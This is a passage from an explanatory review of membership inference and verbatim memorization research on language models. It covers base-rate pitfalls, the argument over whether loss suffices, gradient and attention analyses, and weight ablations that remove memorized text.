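Researchers still use date-based data, partly because it is hard to avoid with commercial models. *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) looks for signs of membership in the reasoning traces (the intermediate text a model writes before answering) of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini. Its exploratory comparison used 100 passages from books known to be in the companies' training data and 100 from books published after May 2025. The traces differed between the groups, but a model might also reason differently about an unfamiliar new book than about an old, widely discussed one, even if it had trained on neither.

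### Results on matched data

The cleanest solution is to choose the members at random from a single pool, so that members and non-members differ systematically only in whether the model trained on them. This requires control over training, which is why some researchers build model suites with randomly inserted texts. For the largest strong membership test so far, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of C4, a large collection of web text.

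In the most realistic setting, each model made one pass over about 20 training tokens per parameter, and LiRA used 128 reference models. The AUC never reached 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 for one with 489 million and 0.553 for the largest. Size alone did not explain the differences, but when the researchers kept the training data fixed, membership was consistently easier to detect in larger models.

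Repetition made a bigger difference, raising the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the same data. Texts the model had trained on recently were easier to detect than earlier ones, and longer texts were often easier than shorter ones. But a different random order of the training data could reverse the decision about an individual text. The published version, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), describes many of these decisions as statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

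Fine-tuning gives very different results, because the data set is small and the model often trains on it several times. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts and used another 10,000 from the same data set as non-members. Their test uses the original model as the reference and looks only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. There it measures how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token:

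$$\delta_t = \log P_{\text{fine-tuned}}(z_t \mid z_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{original}}(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases. If the changes at three such positions are +0.6, +0.3 and −0.1, the score is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The reasoning is that easy tokens reveal little because both models tend to do well on them, whereas training on a text also raises the probability of tokens the model still gets wrong.

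On short news articles, this test found 99.0% of the members at a false positive rate of 1% when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. It found 17.6% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. For GPT-2, it found 82.6% with full fine-tuning and 1.5% with LoRA. So a developer's choice of fine-tuning method can matter more than the size of the model. A strong result on a fine-tuned model is also weak evidence about how well the test would work on the much larger body of text from the model's original training.

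### Members that the model cannot reproduce

A membership test can detect that a text was in the training data even when the model has practically no chance of generating it, because the test needs only a small shift in the loss. Suppose that training raises the typical probability of each correct token in a 50-token passage from 20% to 22%. The passage becomes 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. Comparison with a good reference model might reveal that change, but the probability of generating the passage is still about 10⁻³³.

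To look for this gap, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had scored most strongly as members of the 140-million-parameter model's training set. Of these, 713 were members. They then calculated the probability of extracting each text's second 50 tokens from its first 50. Even for the member easiest to extract, the probability was about 1 in 100,000, so extracting it with 90% probability would take about 230,000 attempts.

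Membership scores and extraction therefore measure different things, at least in a small model that has trained on each text once. The 713 texts are members but not memorized sequences. Half of the pool consisted of members, yet 287 of the 1,000 most confident verdicts were wrong.

### A text-only test and the base rate

In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) use sampling to estimate a chatbot's token probabilities when these are unavailable. For each word of a text, they give the model the preceding words, ask for the next one several times and count how often it returns the right word. Because exact matches are rare, they give partial credit for answers with a similar meaning. Averaging the logarithms of these estimates gives an approximate log-likelihood for the whole text, which is the loss with its sign reversed.

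They then repeat the procedure with other texts placed in front of the passage, first known non-members and then known members. The final score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, divided by the original one:

$$S(z) = \frac{\widehat{LL}_{\text{non-member}}(z) - \widehat{LL}_{\text{member}}(z)}{\widehat{LL}(z)}$$

On three commercial models, the test identified an average of 42.0% of the members at a 5% false positive rate: 67.3% for GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 22.1% for Claude-4.5-Haiku.

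Those rates don't say how often a positive verdict is right, because that also depends on how common members are among the texts tested. If π is the share of members, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the share of positive verdicts that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose that one text in ten is a member and someone tests 1,000 texts. The test flags 42 of the 100 members and 45 of the 900 non-members. Only 42 of the 87 positive verdicts, or about 48%, are right. The same calculation for other base rates gives these shares of correct positive verdicts:

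| Model tested | Half are members | One in ten | One in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 93% | 60% | 12% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Average rates | 89% | 48% | 8% |

The benchmark contained 120 members and 120 non-members, so the column for equal numbers matches the researchers' test conditions. An author who suspects that a company trained on a particular book may have good independent reasons to start from a high probability that it did, but someone screening a large archive for stolen texts probably doesn't. The estimates are also rough, because a false positive rate of 5% corresponds to only about six of the 120 non-members.

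Outsiders can be sure that a commercial model didn't train on a text only if the text is newer than the model, so this test, too, may be detecting dates rather than membership. The added texts could make this problem worse, since the score may partly measure which set of examples a passage resembles. In an experiment on the open model Pythia-6.9B, the AUC was 0.588 without the added texts and 0.848 with them. It fell to 0.487 when Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven examples in each set, and to 0.565 when they used correctly labeled examples from GitHub, a site for sharing code. A blind baseline would be a useful addition, though these results don't prove that the test detects dates.

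### The argument that the loss is enough

Someone with the weights can compute the loss exactly, whereas Niu and colleagues needed about 30 queries per word to approximate it on the commercial models. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argue in *White-box vs Black-box* that once the tester knows the loss, the weights add nothing more to a membership test.

Their derivation begins with Bayes' rule. Let *w* be the weights, *z* the text in question and *R* the rest of the training data. Let *m* equal 1 if *z* is a member and 0 if it is not, and let λ be the probability of membership before the test. Then

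$$\log\frac{P(m=1 \mid w,z,R)}{P(m=0 \mid w,z,R)} = \log\frac{P(w \mid m=1,z,R)}{P(w \mid m=0,z,R)} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

The argument so far holds for any training method. The test depends on how likely training was to produce exactly these weights with *z* in the training data and without it.

The next step is the crucial assumption. Training is partly random, and Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending up with particular weights depends only on their total loss on the training data:

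$$P(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{i \in \text{data}} \ell(w,z_i)\right)$$

The temperature κ controls how random the training is. At a low temperature, training almost always ends at weights with nearly the lowest possible loss.

Now write $p_R(w)$ for the distribution of weights that results from training on *R* alone. Adding *z* to the data adds one term to the sum, which multiplies the probability of each set of weights by $e^{-\ell(w,z)/\kappa}$. The result must again add up to 1, so

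$$P(w \mid m=1,z,R) = \frac{e^{-\ell(w,z)/\kappa}\,p_R(w)}{\int e^{-\ell(u,z)/\kappa}\,p_R(u)\,du}$$

If *z* is not a member, the probability is simply $p_R(w)$. When we divide one by the other, $p_R(w)$ cancels, and with it everything about the weights except the loss on *z*:

$$\log\frac{P(w \mid m=1,z,R)}{P(w \mid m=0,z,R)} = \frac{\tau_R(z)-\ell(w,z)}{\kappa}$$

where

$$\tau_R(z) = -\kappa \log \int e^{-\ell(u,z)/\kappa}\,p_R(u)\,du$$

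The quantity $\tau_R(z)$ is a kind of average loss on *z* among models that didn't train on it. It measures how hard the text is and does not depend on the weights of the model under test. The best test therefore compares the model's loss with a threshold that varies from text to text. For example, if the loss is 2κ below the threshold and one text in ten is a member, the odds of membership rise from 1/9 to e²/9, a probability of about 45%. The test gives the same result for any two models with the same loss on *z*, however different their weights.

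The formula also explains the standard tests. Using one threshold for all texts gives the simple loss test, while estimating a separate threshold for each text requires reference models. In an experiment on small images, separate thresholds raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6%.

The most important assumption behind this conclusion is that two sets of weights with the same total training loss are equally likely. The derivation also assumes that each text's membership is independent of the others' and that the tester can calculate or estimate the threshold. A tester who doesn't know the rest of the training data has to average over the possibilities. "Black-box" access here means that the tester sees the exact loss on the correct answer, which is much more than many chatbot users get. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still gives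 this result as one reason to study only black-box tests.

### Why real training breaks the assumption

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption about how training distributes the weights. Developers train neural networks with variants of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. The assumed distribution would require infinitely small steps and carefully designed noise. Real training takes a finite number of sizable steps, so the final weights depend on more than the total loss.

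Using earlier mathematical work on such training, Suri and colleagues derive a different optimal score. It contains the loss on *z* but also terms built from gradients and from the Hessian *H*, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the final weights. Leaving out constants, the two most important terms are

$$\left\|H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,z)\right\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(H^{-1}\nabla L_R(w)\right)^{\top}\left(H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,z)\right)$$

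where $L_R$ is the loss on the rest of the training data. The vector $H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,z)$ estimates how far, and in which direction, the text *z* would move the weights. The left-hand term measures the size of that movement, and the other measures how well it lines up with the influence of the remaining data. Two models could have the same loss on a text but differ in these terms, and nobody can calculate them from the loss alone.

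Suri and colleagues make assumptions too, namely that the loss is roughly quadratic near the final weights, that training has settled into a stable state, and that removing one example leaves the curvature unchanged. These may not hold for a large language model either. But to refute the claim that the loss is always enough for a membership test, they only need to show that it is not enough for one ordinary way of training.

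They tested the new score on small networks, choosing each model's members at random. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, the networks had a single hidden layer of 32 neurons. The score reached an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 13.7% of the members, while LiRA found 4.7%. The new score's AUC was slightly higher than LiRA's on images of clothing (0.594 against 0.578) but lower on handwritten digits (0.542 against 0.568).

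The new test requires access to every other training record, which gives it an advantage over LiRA. Without that access, its performance drops severely. To check whether the extra data explained the gain, the researchers also gave it to a loss-based test, using a smaller version of the shopping data. The loss-based test scored 0.737 and the new test 0.791, which suggests that the weights themselves contributed something. The new test doesn't need reference models, but it needs the Hessian, a matrix that would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Approximations avoid storing the matrix, but the calculation is still slow for each record.

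The reply therefore succeeds as a matter of theory, while the size of the benefit for language models remains an empirical question.

### Gradients, hidden states and attention

Several researchers have tried to answer this question with simpler internal measurements. In *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), the tester changes the weights by one small step in the direction that makes the model worse at a candidate text. Before and after the step, the tester records the loss, the score of the correct token and a summary of the final layer's running state, and then measures how far that state moved. A simple classifier trained on labeled members and non-members uses these measurements to predict whether the text was in the training data.

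Ranjan and colleagues tested this on three models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00, while the best output-only baseline reached 0.82 to 0.90. The two were nearly tied on one of the nine combinations of model and data set.

The data are a serious problem for this comparison. The members were facts from the fine-tuning data, while the non-members were either facts about events after the model's original training or questions paired with wrong answers. A classifier with access to the model's internal state might separate these groups by detecting that an answer is false or unfamiliar. The groups are more alike in format than in content, although the researchers describe them as coming from the same distribution. The classifier also learned from labeled examples, which a fixed score based on the model's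 outputs does not use.

Even taken at face value, the results show only a small benefit from the gradient step. For one model, removing all the measurements made after the step reduced the AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950, so most of the useful information was already available before the weights changed.

Other tests examine the hidden states, the model's running state at each layer, instead of the weights. *LUMIA* (2024) trains linear probes on them, simple classifiers that look for a direction separating members from non-members. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied such probes to two kinds of data and compared them with blind baselines. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.78 when a date separated members from non-members. On two data sets where the non-members were held out from the same sources as the members, probes at the second-to-last layer reached only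 0.553 and 0.605.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the date-based data tested membership in one model's original training data, and the held-out data tested membership in another model's later training data. Still, we would expect this drop if differences in date had inflated the higher figure. The probe on the date-based data beat its blind baseline by a wide margin, but it could have done so without detecting membership. The baseline used word frequencies and surface statistics, and a language model's hidden states probably represent a text's topic and period much better than word counts do.

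Dai and colleagues also used the hidden states to test whether training adds information about a text or makes the model use that information more, which can't be determined from outputs. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct next token, which estimates how much information is available. They compared it with the prediction that the model's own output matrix makes from the same state, which shows how much the model can readily use. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model, with members chosen at random from two sets of mathematics problems.

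With ordinary fine-tuning, both measures improved more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with repeated training. A second method, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model reconstruct candidate texts, left the available information largely unchanged but reduced how much of it the model could use. This reduction was smaller for members. At the final layer, one version of the method produced a gap of 0.18 to 0.20 in the loss. Someone with access only to the outputs could measure that gap but couldn't tell where it came from.

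Attention is another candidate signal. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) combines attention patterns with hidden states, and *AttenMIA* (2026) builds its test on attention. However, *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) measured each signal's contribution and found almost none from attention. It tested a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. After the model was fine-tuned on texts from six sources, a classifier using 46 internal and output measurements reached an average AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.816 for the best earlier test, which used only the model's losses.

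Members and non-members came from the same six sources, with a limit on how much wording they shared, so the groups were better matched than in the G-Drift study. Most of the gain came from using the loss more thoroughly, not from looking inside the model. Removing the loss measurements, which were taken with different shares of the words masked, lowered the AUC by 0.130, while removing any one group of attention measurements lowered it by less than 0.006. A classifier trained on attention patterns alone, taken from other models, reached only 0.525. These results are broadly consistent with the 2019 argument, even if its proof doesn't apply here.

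Suri and colleagues' result on shopping records, in networks with 32 hidden neurons, is still the cleanest evidence that access to the weights helps membership tests. For large language models, the high scores tend to come from tests that involve fine-tuning, doubtful matching of members and non-members, or both.

### From the weights back to the training data

All these tests start with a candidate text. A more ambitious approach would recover the training data from the weights alone. Niv Haim and colleagues achieved this for small image classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). They used a mathematical result about certain simple networks that continue training after they classify every example correctly. Up to an overall scale, the weights of such a network approach a weighted sum of gradients on the training examples:

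$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, \nabla_w \Phi(w;x_i)$$

Here $\Phi(w;x_i)$ is the network's output for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the image's class, and $\alpha_i$ is a nonnegative coefficient. Only the images closest to the boundary between the two classes have coefficients above zero.

An attacker who has the weights can solve for the images and coefficients by starting with random images and adjusting them until the right-hand side reproduces the weights. Haim and colleagues recovered many recognizable training images from a network trained on 500 small photographs to tell vehicles from animals. They needed the complete weights and the network's design, but no candidate images. The method can't recover examples far from the boundary, because they contribute no term to the sum.

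This is an exception to the rule that a search inside a network must start from a known example, but it doesn't carry over easily to language models. Developers normally stop training a language model before it predicts every token correctly, and tokens can't change gradually as pixels can. The method also needs enough weights, because each weight provides only one equation. The network has more weights than the roughly 1.5 million pixel values in the 500 photographs. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights but trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights could not determine all of that text even if those equations held.

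John X. Morris and colleagues try only to approximate a model's training data in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025). Their method needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and a large collection of public documents. It selects documents whose gradients would together push the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. They then train a new model on the selected documents to see whether it performs like the fine-tuned model.

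A model that sorts news articles by topic reached 65% accuracy when trained on documents chosen at random, 80% when trained on the documents the method selected, and 88% when trained on the real training data. In a second experiment, on web documents, the method's selection reduced perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. The method recovers a useful substitute for the training data. It can select a document that the developer never used if that document has a similar effect on the weights, and it can't return a private text that is missing from the public collection.

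## Reading gradients and attention patterns

Membership tests reduce their measurements of a model's internals to one score per text. Other researchers keep the measurements separate to find which layers, heads or weights show a difference between memorized and ordinary texts. They start with texts they know the model can reproduce and try to work out how it does so. Most examine either gradients, which describe how the loss would respond to a change in the weights, or attention patterns, which describe how much each token draws on earlier ones.

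### What a gradient measures

A parameter gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to one weight. If the slope is −0.3, raising the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.003. But a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes from the weight's current value, so it may not predict the effect of removing the weight, which is usually a large change.

A toy case shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a model must choose between the correct token and one rival, and that the correct token leads by a score of $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the *x* values are activations and the *w* values are weights. The correct token's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient for each weight is

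$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = -(1-p)\,x_j$$

Suppose the weights are 1 and 0 and the activations are 1 and 3. The correct token then has a probability of 73%, and the gradients are −0.27 for the first weight and −0.81 for the second. The second gradient is three times as large, but the correct token's lead comes entirely from the first weight. The second weight is already zero, so removing it would change nothing.

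If training then raises the first weight to 5, the probability rises to 99.3% and the weight's gradient shrinks to −0.007, about a fortieth of what it was. Yet the weight matters more than before, because without it the model would give each of the two tokens a probability of 50%. In general, the better a model has memorized a text, the smaller the gradients on that text tend to be. So the size of a gradient alone doesn't show whether a weight stores a text. Researchers need to compare the pattern of gradients with the pattern for other texts, and then change the weights and measure the effect on the model's output.

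### Memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo

In an early study of this kind, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. They chose it because its training data, a collection of text and code called the Pile, is public. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs and compared its greedy continuation with the next 50. The model reproduced all 50 of those tokens for 442 paragraphs. For the non-memorized set, they used another 12,422 paragraphs on which it produced at most ten correct tokens before its first mistake.

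Each layer of this model has 50 weight matrices, four for each of its 12 attention heads and two for the feed-forward block. The researchers scored each matrix *c* in layer *l* by the largest absolute gradient among its weights:

$$A_{l,c} = \max_d \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_{l,c,d}}\right|$$

They averaged these scores over 50 paragraphs of each kind. The non-memorized paragraphs had larger gradients overall, as we would expect from the toy case, but the memorized paragraphs had a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its abstract describes the lower-layer gradients of memorized paragraphs as larger than those of other text, while a figure caption describes them as smaller in absolute terms. A difference in proportion best fits both descriptions.

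The researchers then computed gradients for an objective that combined raising the loss on a memorized paragraph with keeping the model's predictions on non-memorized ones unchanged. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the model's second layer, counting from zero) stood out. This matrix determines what information the head takes from the tokens it attends to. The head attends mostly to rare words. Across many paragraphs, the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it received from this head was −0.97. In the sign-up text for a political newsletter, the head attended mainly to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words.

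Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. This is plausible, but the correlation comes from paragraphs in general, including ones the model had not memorized, so the head probably picks out rare words in any text. The model could therefore rely on the head to recognize a passage even if the head contains none of the passage's wording.

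A second experiment supports the idea of a signature. The researchers replaced one token of the prefix at a time with a random one. Replacing "email" in the newsletter text, about 20 tokens before the continuation began, made the model get 45 of its 50 previously correct tokens wrong. Most replacements had a much smaller effect. On average, a replacement changed 12 tokens of the continuation for memorized paragraphs and 33 for non-memorized ones, which were compared with the model's own original continuation. Memorized text was therefore harder to disrupt, although replacing one of a few distinctive words could change the continuation completely. The model then usually wrote something else that made sense.

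To check their localization, the researchers trained the model on the combined objective for ten steps, changing only some of the weights. Every continuation started with 50 matching tokens, and these are the average numbers that remained before the first mismatch:

| Weights that training could change | Memorized paragraphs | Non-memorized paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.9 | 45.1 |
| The 0.1% with the largest gradients | 26.8 | 45.8 |
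| A random 0.1% | 49.8 | 44.9 |

Training only the selected weights worked as well as training the whole model, while training the random ones barely affected the memorized text. However, the researchers had selected weights with large gradients on the same objective they then optimized, and a large gradient means that changing the weight moves the objective. Random weights are therefore an easy comparison to beat, and weights with large gradients on ordinary text would have been a harder one. The selected 0.1% also amounts to about 125,000 weights, and even after training them the model still reproduced more than half of the average continuation. When a harder version of the test required the model to learn a different continuation for each paragraph, training the selected weights was less effective than training all of them and did more damage to other text than in the first test.

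Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used the same model to study starting a memorized passage and continuing it as separate steps, which the gradient study treats as one. They shortened the prefixes of memorized Wikipedia passages until the model only just failed to reproduce the passages. For instance, after a shortened prefix about a South Korean fencer, the model continued with "who" where the training text had a full stop. They then swapped internal activations between pairs of similar prompts, using gradients to estimate the effect of each swap, and looked for the smallest set of connections between components that accounted for at least 85% of the difference in behavior.

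Sets of at most 5% of the connections were enough to start a memorized passage or continue it. Sets found for starting a passage could also continue it, but those found for continuing it could not start one. Sets that prevented memorization in Wikipedia text also did so in code, emails and web pages, whereas sets that induced it worked less well outside their own type of text. We would expect this if many kinds of passages share some early processing, and interrupting it stops any of them.

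### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

The 442 paragraphs include newsletter forms, web code and trademark notices, and a model may not produce all of these in the same way. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides memorized text into three categories. Recitation covers sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, such as software licenses and Bible verses. Reconstruction covers sequences that follow a simple template, either repeating a phrase or counting upward. Recollection covers the remaining memorized sequences, which are rare and follow neither template.

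They applied these categories to Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The researchers set the boundary for recitation at six copies because the losses of memorized and non-memorized texts differed most there. Above that point, a low loss doesn't reliably indicate memorization, because the model predicts almost all frequent text well. Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size, but recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorized sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

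The categories depend only on the text and on how often it occurs, so they don't establish that the model has three ways of remembering. Huang and colleagues doubt that recollection in particular is what it appears to be. They examined the rarest 6% of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized. Of these, 54% were filled-in templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt, 21% were variants of other texts with different spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% followed patterns such as number series, and 8% combined several common patterns. Checkpoints saved before the model encountered a sequence could sometimes already produce it.

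They also inserted new texts into the training data once each and tested the model repeatedly over the following steps. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of them with 128 sequences in each training step, and it remembered less when there were more. Pythia's actual training used 1,024 sequences per step. Some of what the taxonomy calls recollection may therefore be reconstruction from patterns more varied than repeating and counting.

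### Following a text through training

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* adopts the categories of recitation and recollection and asks how each kind of text becomes memorized. Its method breaks down the change in a text's loss at every training step. A step moves the weights from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$, and this movement is the sum of several parts. Each text in the batch contributes one. Momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates, contributes another, and so does weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly. If the step subtracts the parts $u_s^{\rho}$ from the weights, the loss on a text *x* changes by

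$$\ell(\theta_{s+1};x)-\ell(\theta_s;x) = -\sum_{\rho}\|\Phi_s(x)\|\;\|u_s^{\rho}\|\;\cos\!\left(\Phi_s(x),u_s^{\rho}\right)$$

Here $\Phi_s(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on *x*, averaged along the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. Averaging makes the equation exact, while using only the gradient at the old weights would make it approximate. The length of $\Phi_s(x)$ is the text's sensitivity, or how strongly its loss changes with the weights. The length of $u_s^{\rho}$ is the size of that part of the update. The cosine, from −1 to 1, measures the alignment between the two vectors. An update with positive alignment lowers the loss on *x*, and one with negative alignment raises it. An update with zero alignment leaves the loss unchanged, however large the update is.

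For example, suppose a passage has a sensitivity of 2, and its appearance in a batch contributes an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.3. The loss on the passage falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006. In each later step, other texts contribute an update of size 0.05 with an alignment of −0.005, which raises the loss by 0.0005. After 12 such steps the reduction is gone, unless the passage has appeared again. If the alignment with other texts were zero, the reduction would last.

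The researchers applied this method to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences, along with equal numbers of frequent and rare sequences that the finished model could not reproduce. They excluded code and repetitive text. Pythia's developers published checkpoints but not the internal state of the training algorithm, so the researchers simulated one update at each checkpoint, with their sequences added to the batch. They left out momentum and estimated how training would have scaled the update. The results describe the effect a text would have had if it had occurred at that point in training, not the effect of its actual occurrences.

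In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on memorized texts diverged from that of the control groups within the first 1% of training, after 256 steps for recited sequences and 1,000 for recollected ones. For most of training, updates from a text's own occurrences had an average alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other training data worked increasingly against the recited sequences but had an average alignment close to zero with the recollected ones.

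The researchers conclude that frequent texts need repetition because other training data keeps overwriting them, while the rare texts that a model memorizes survive because little else interferes with them. The interference may instead result from memorization. Repetition may push the loss on a text far below what the rest of the data would support, so that training on anything else tends to raise it again. The frequent texts that the model did not memorize faced no such interference, which fits this explanation at least as well as the first. The method can measure how much updates oppose each other, but it can't determine why they do.

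### Predicting what the model will memorize

If memorized texts separate this early, they should be identifiable before training ends. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the 64 memorized sequences from the 64 controls, using measurements from a single checkpoint. After 10,000 steps, about 7% of the way through training, the loss alone gave 84.4% accuracy. Sensitivity, update size and alignment gave 75.0% without the loss and 90.6% with it. The combined classifier peaked at 96.1% after 40,000 steps.

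Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the loss, which can be measured without looking inside the model. With 128 sequences, the gain from 84.4% to 90.6% is eight more correct answers. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the gain at the same point was larger, from 77.3% to 88.3%, or 14 answers. Larger models predict ordinary text better, so a low loss is weaker evidence of memorization, and the internal measurements seem most useful for these models. But the test used equal numbers of memorized and other texts. Memorized texts are much rarer in real training data, so the base rate would be a problem here, as it is for membership tests.

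The study also shows that the output test can give different results on different computers. The researchers took their memorized sequences from a public list that other scientists had compiled by running the Pythia models over the training data. When they ran the same models on their own computers, the models failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, which the researchers attribute to small numerical differences in hardware and software. If two tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%, a rounding difference can reverse their order and make the sequence fail the test.

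The taxonomy of Prashanth and colleagues relies on the same list. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* also takes its Pythia sequences from that list, but largely avoids the problem by counting how many the model reproduces before and after removing attention heads.

### Removing a tiny fraction of the weights

The decomposition also scores every weight by how much that weight helped lower the loss on the memorized sequences whenever they appeared in training. The researchers set the highest-scoring weights to zero and tested which sequences the finished model could still reproduce.

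The first attempt illustrates why a large gradient-based score doesn't show that a weight stores memorized text. The highest-scoring weights were mostly in the input embeddings, and removing them damaged the control texts as well as the memorized ones. The researchers concluded that these high scores were a by-product of training and excluded the embeddings.

Setting about 0.002% of the remaining weights to zero, fewer than 20,000 in total, was enough to stop the 1-billion-parameter model from reproducing almost any of the memorized sequences. Most of these weights were in the attention layers. The loss on the control texts rose by less than 0.1, so perplexity increased by at most about 10%. The researchers could also choose weights using scores from as early as step 2,000, but they then had to remove about ten times as many.

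This is stronger evidence than the tuning test on GPT-Neo, because setting weights to zero does not optimize anything against the memorized text. It still has two weaknesses. The researchers used the same 64 sequences to choose the weights and to judge the result, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to other memorized text. The test also requires the model to reproduce all 32 tokens exactly, so a sequence can fail the test even if it is mostly intact. If the ablation caused the model to choose a wrong token at one position in ten, only 0.9³², or about 3%, of the sequences would still pass.

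The single-head ablation described earlier, from the same study, left only a handful of sequences extractable. It also raised the loss on the control texts by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity, so the model uses that head for ordinary text too. Removing one head was enough to prevent most extraction in models with up to 1 billion parameters, but the researchers found no such head in those with 1.4 billion or more. The layers where memorized texts shared the most attention-related learning were also higher up in the larger models. The researchers suggest that these models have several versions of the mechanism. They searched only the heads in three attention layers per model, so they may also have missed a head that would have had the same effect.

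*Don't Forget!* compares this result to the rare-word head in GPT-Neo. Both heads are in the lowest layers and seem to take part in processing all kinds of text. However, the tuning experiment on GPT-Neo changed selected weights throughout the model, so it did not test whether that head alone was enough.

### Guessed and recalled text

An extraction test counts every exact match, including text the model could have predicted from the prompt. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, use attention patterns to separate such text from text the model recalled. For a sequence of 64 tokens, each attention head produces a 64-by-64 grid that shows how much each token attends to every earlier one. Some features are easy to recognize. Line breaks produce vertical bars, and a repeated phrase produces a diagonal stripe because each repeated token attends to its earlier counterpart.

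Because the grids resemble images, the researchers trained small image classifiers on them, after merging each layer's heads into one grid. They tried 54 ways of dividing text into categories. For each, they trained classifiers on grids from three Pythia models, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and measured how well the classifiers recognized the categories in new examples. They judged each division by the F1 score of its least recognizable category. This score combines the share of a category's examples that the classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct.

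The taxonomy of recitation, reconstruction and recollection, with non-memorized text as a fourth category, scored 64.7%. Its weak point was recollection, where the classifiers recognized only 67% of examples and labeled 18% as reconstruction and 9% as recitation. The best division scored 89.0% with three categories: text that the model had not memorized, text that it guessed and text that it recalled. Having fewer categories makes a high score easier, but this division still scored higher after the researchers corrected for chance.

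Dentan and colleagues classify a memorized sequence as guessed if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if its second half overlaps with its first by at least 50% on one of two standard measures. One measure compares three-word phrases, and the other uses the longest series of words that both halves contain in the same order. All other memorized text counts as recalled. One guessed example comes from a software build file that lists library paths differing only in their last few words. It occurs five times in the training data, so it counts as recollection in the earlier taxonomy, but most of the continuation repeats what is already in the prompt.

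The researchers write that the model guessed "a significant proportion" of the extractable text, but they give no percentage in the paper's text. Readers can't calculate one from the classifier results, because the researchers deliberately used equal numbers of examples from each category.

If this finding holds up, internal evidence has corrected a count based on outputs. The correction is probably in the right direction, but the attention patterns support it less than they seem to. The researchers assigned the labels without using the model, by comparing the two halves of each sequence. The classifiers then showed that highly repetitive texts produce different attention patterns from texts without repetition, which would be true whether or not the model had memorized them. The study did not compare guessed text with non-memorized text that was equally repetitive. If their attention patterns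 looked the same, the classifiers would be detecting repetition, not whether the model had guessed.

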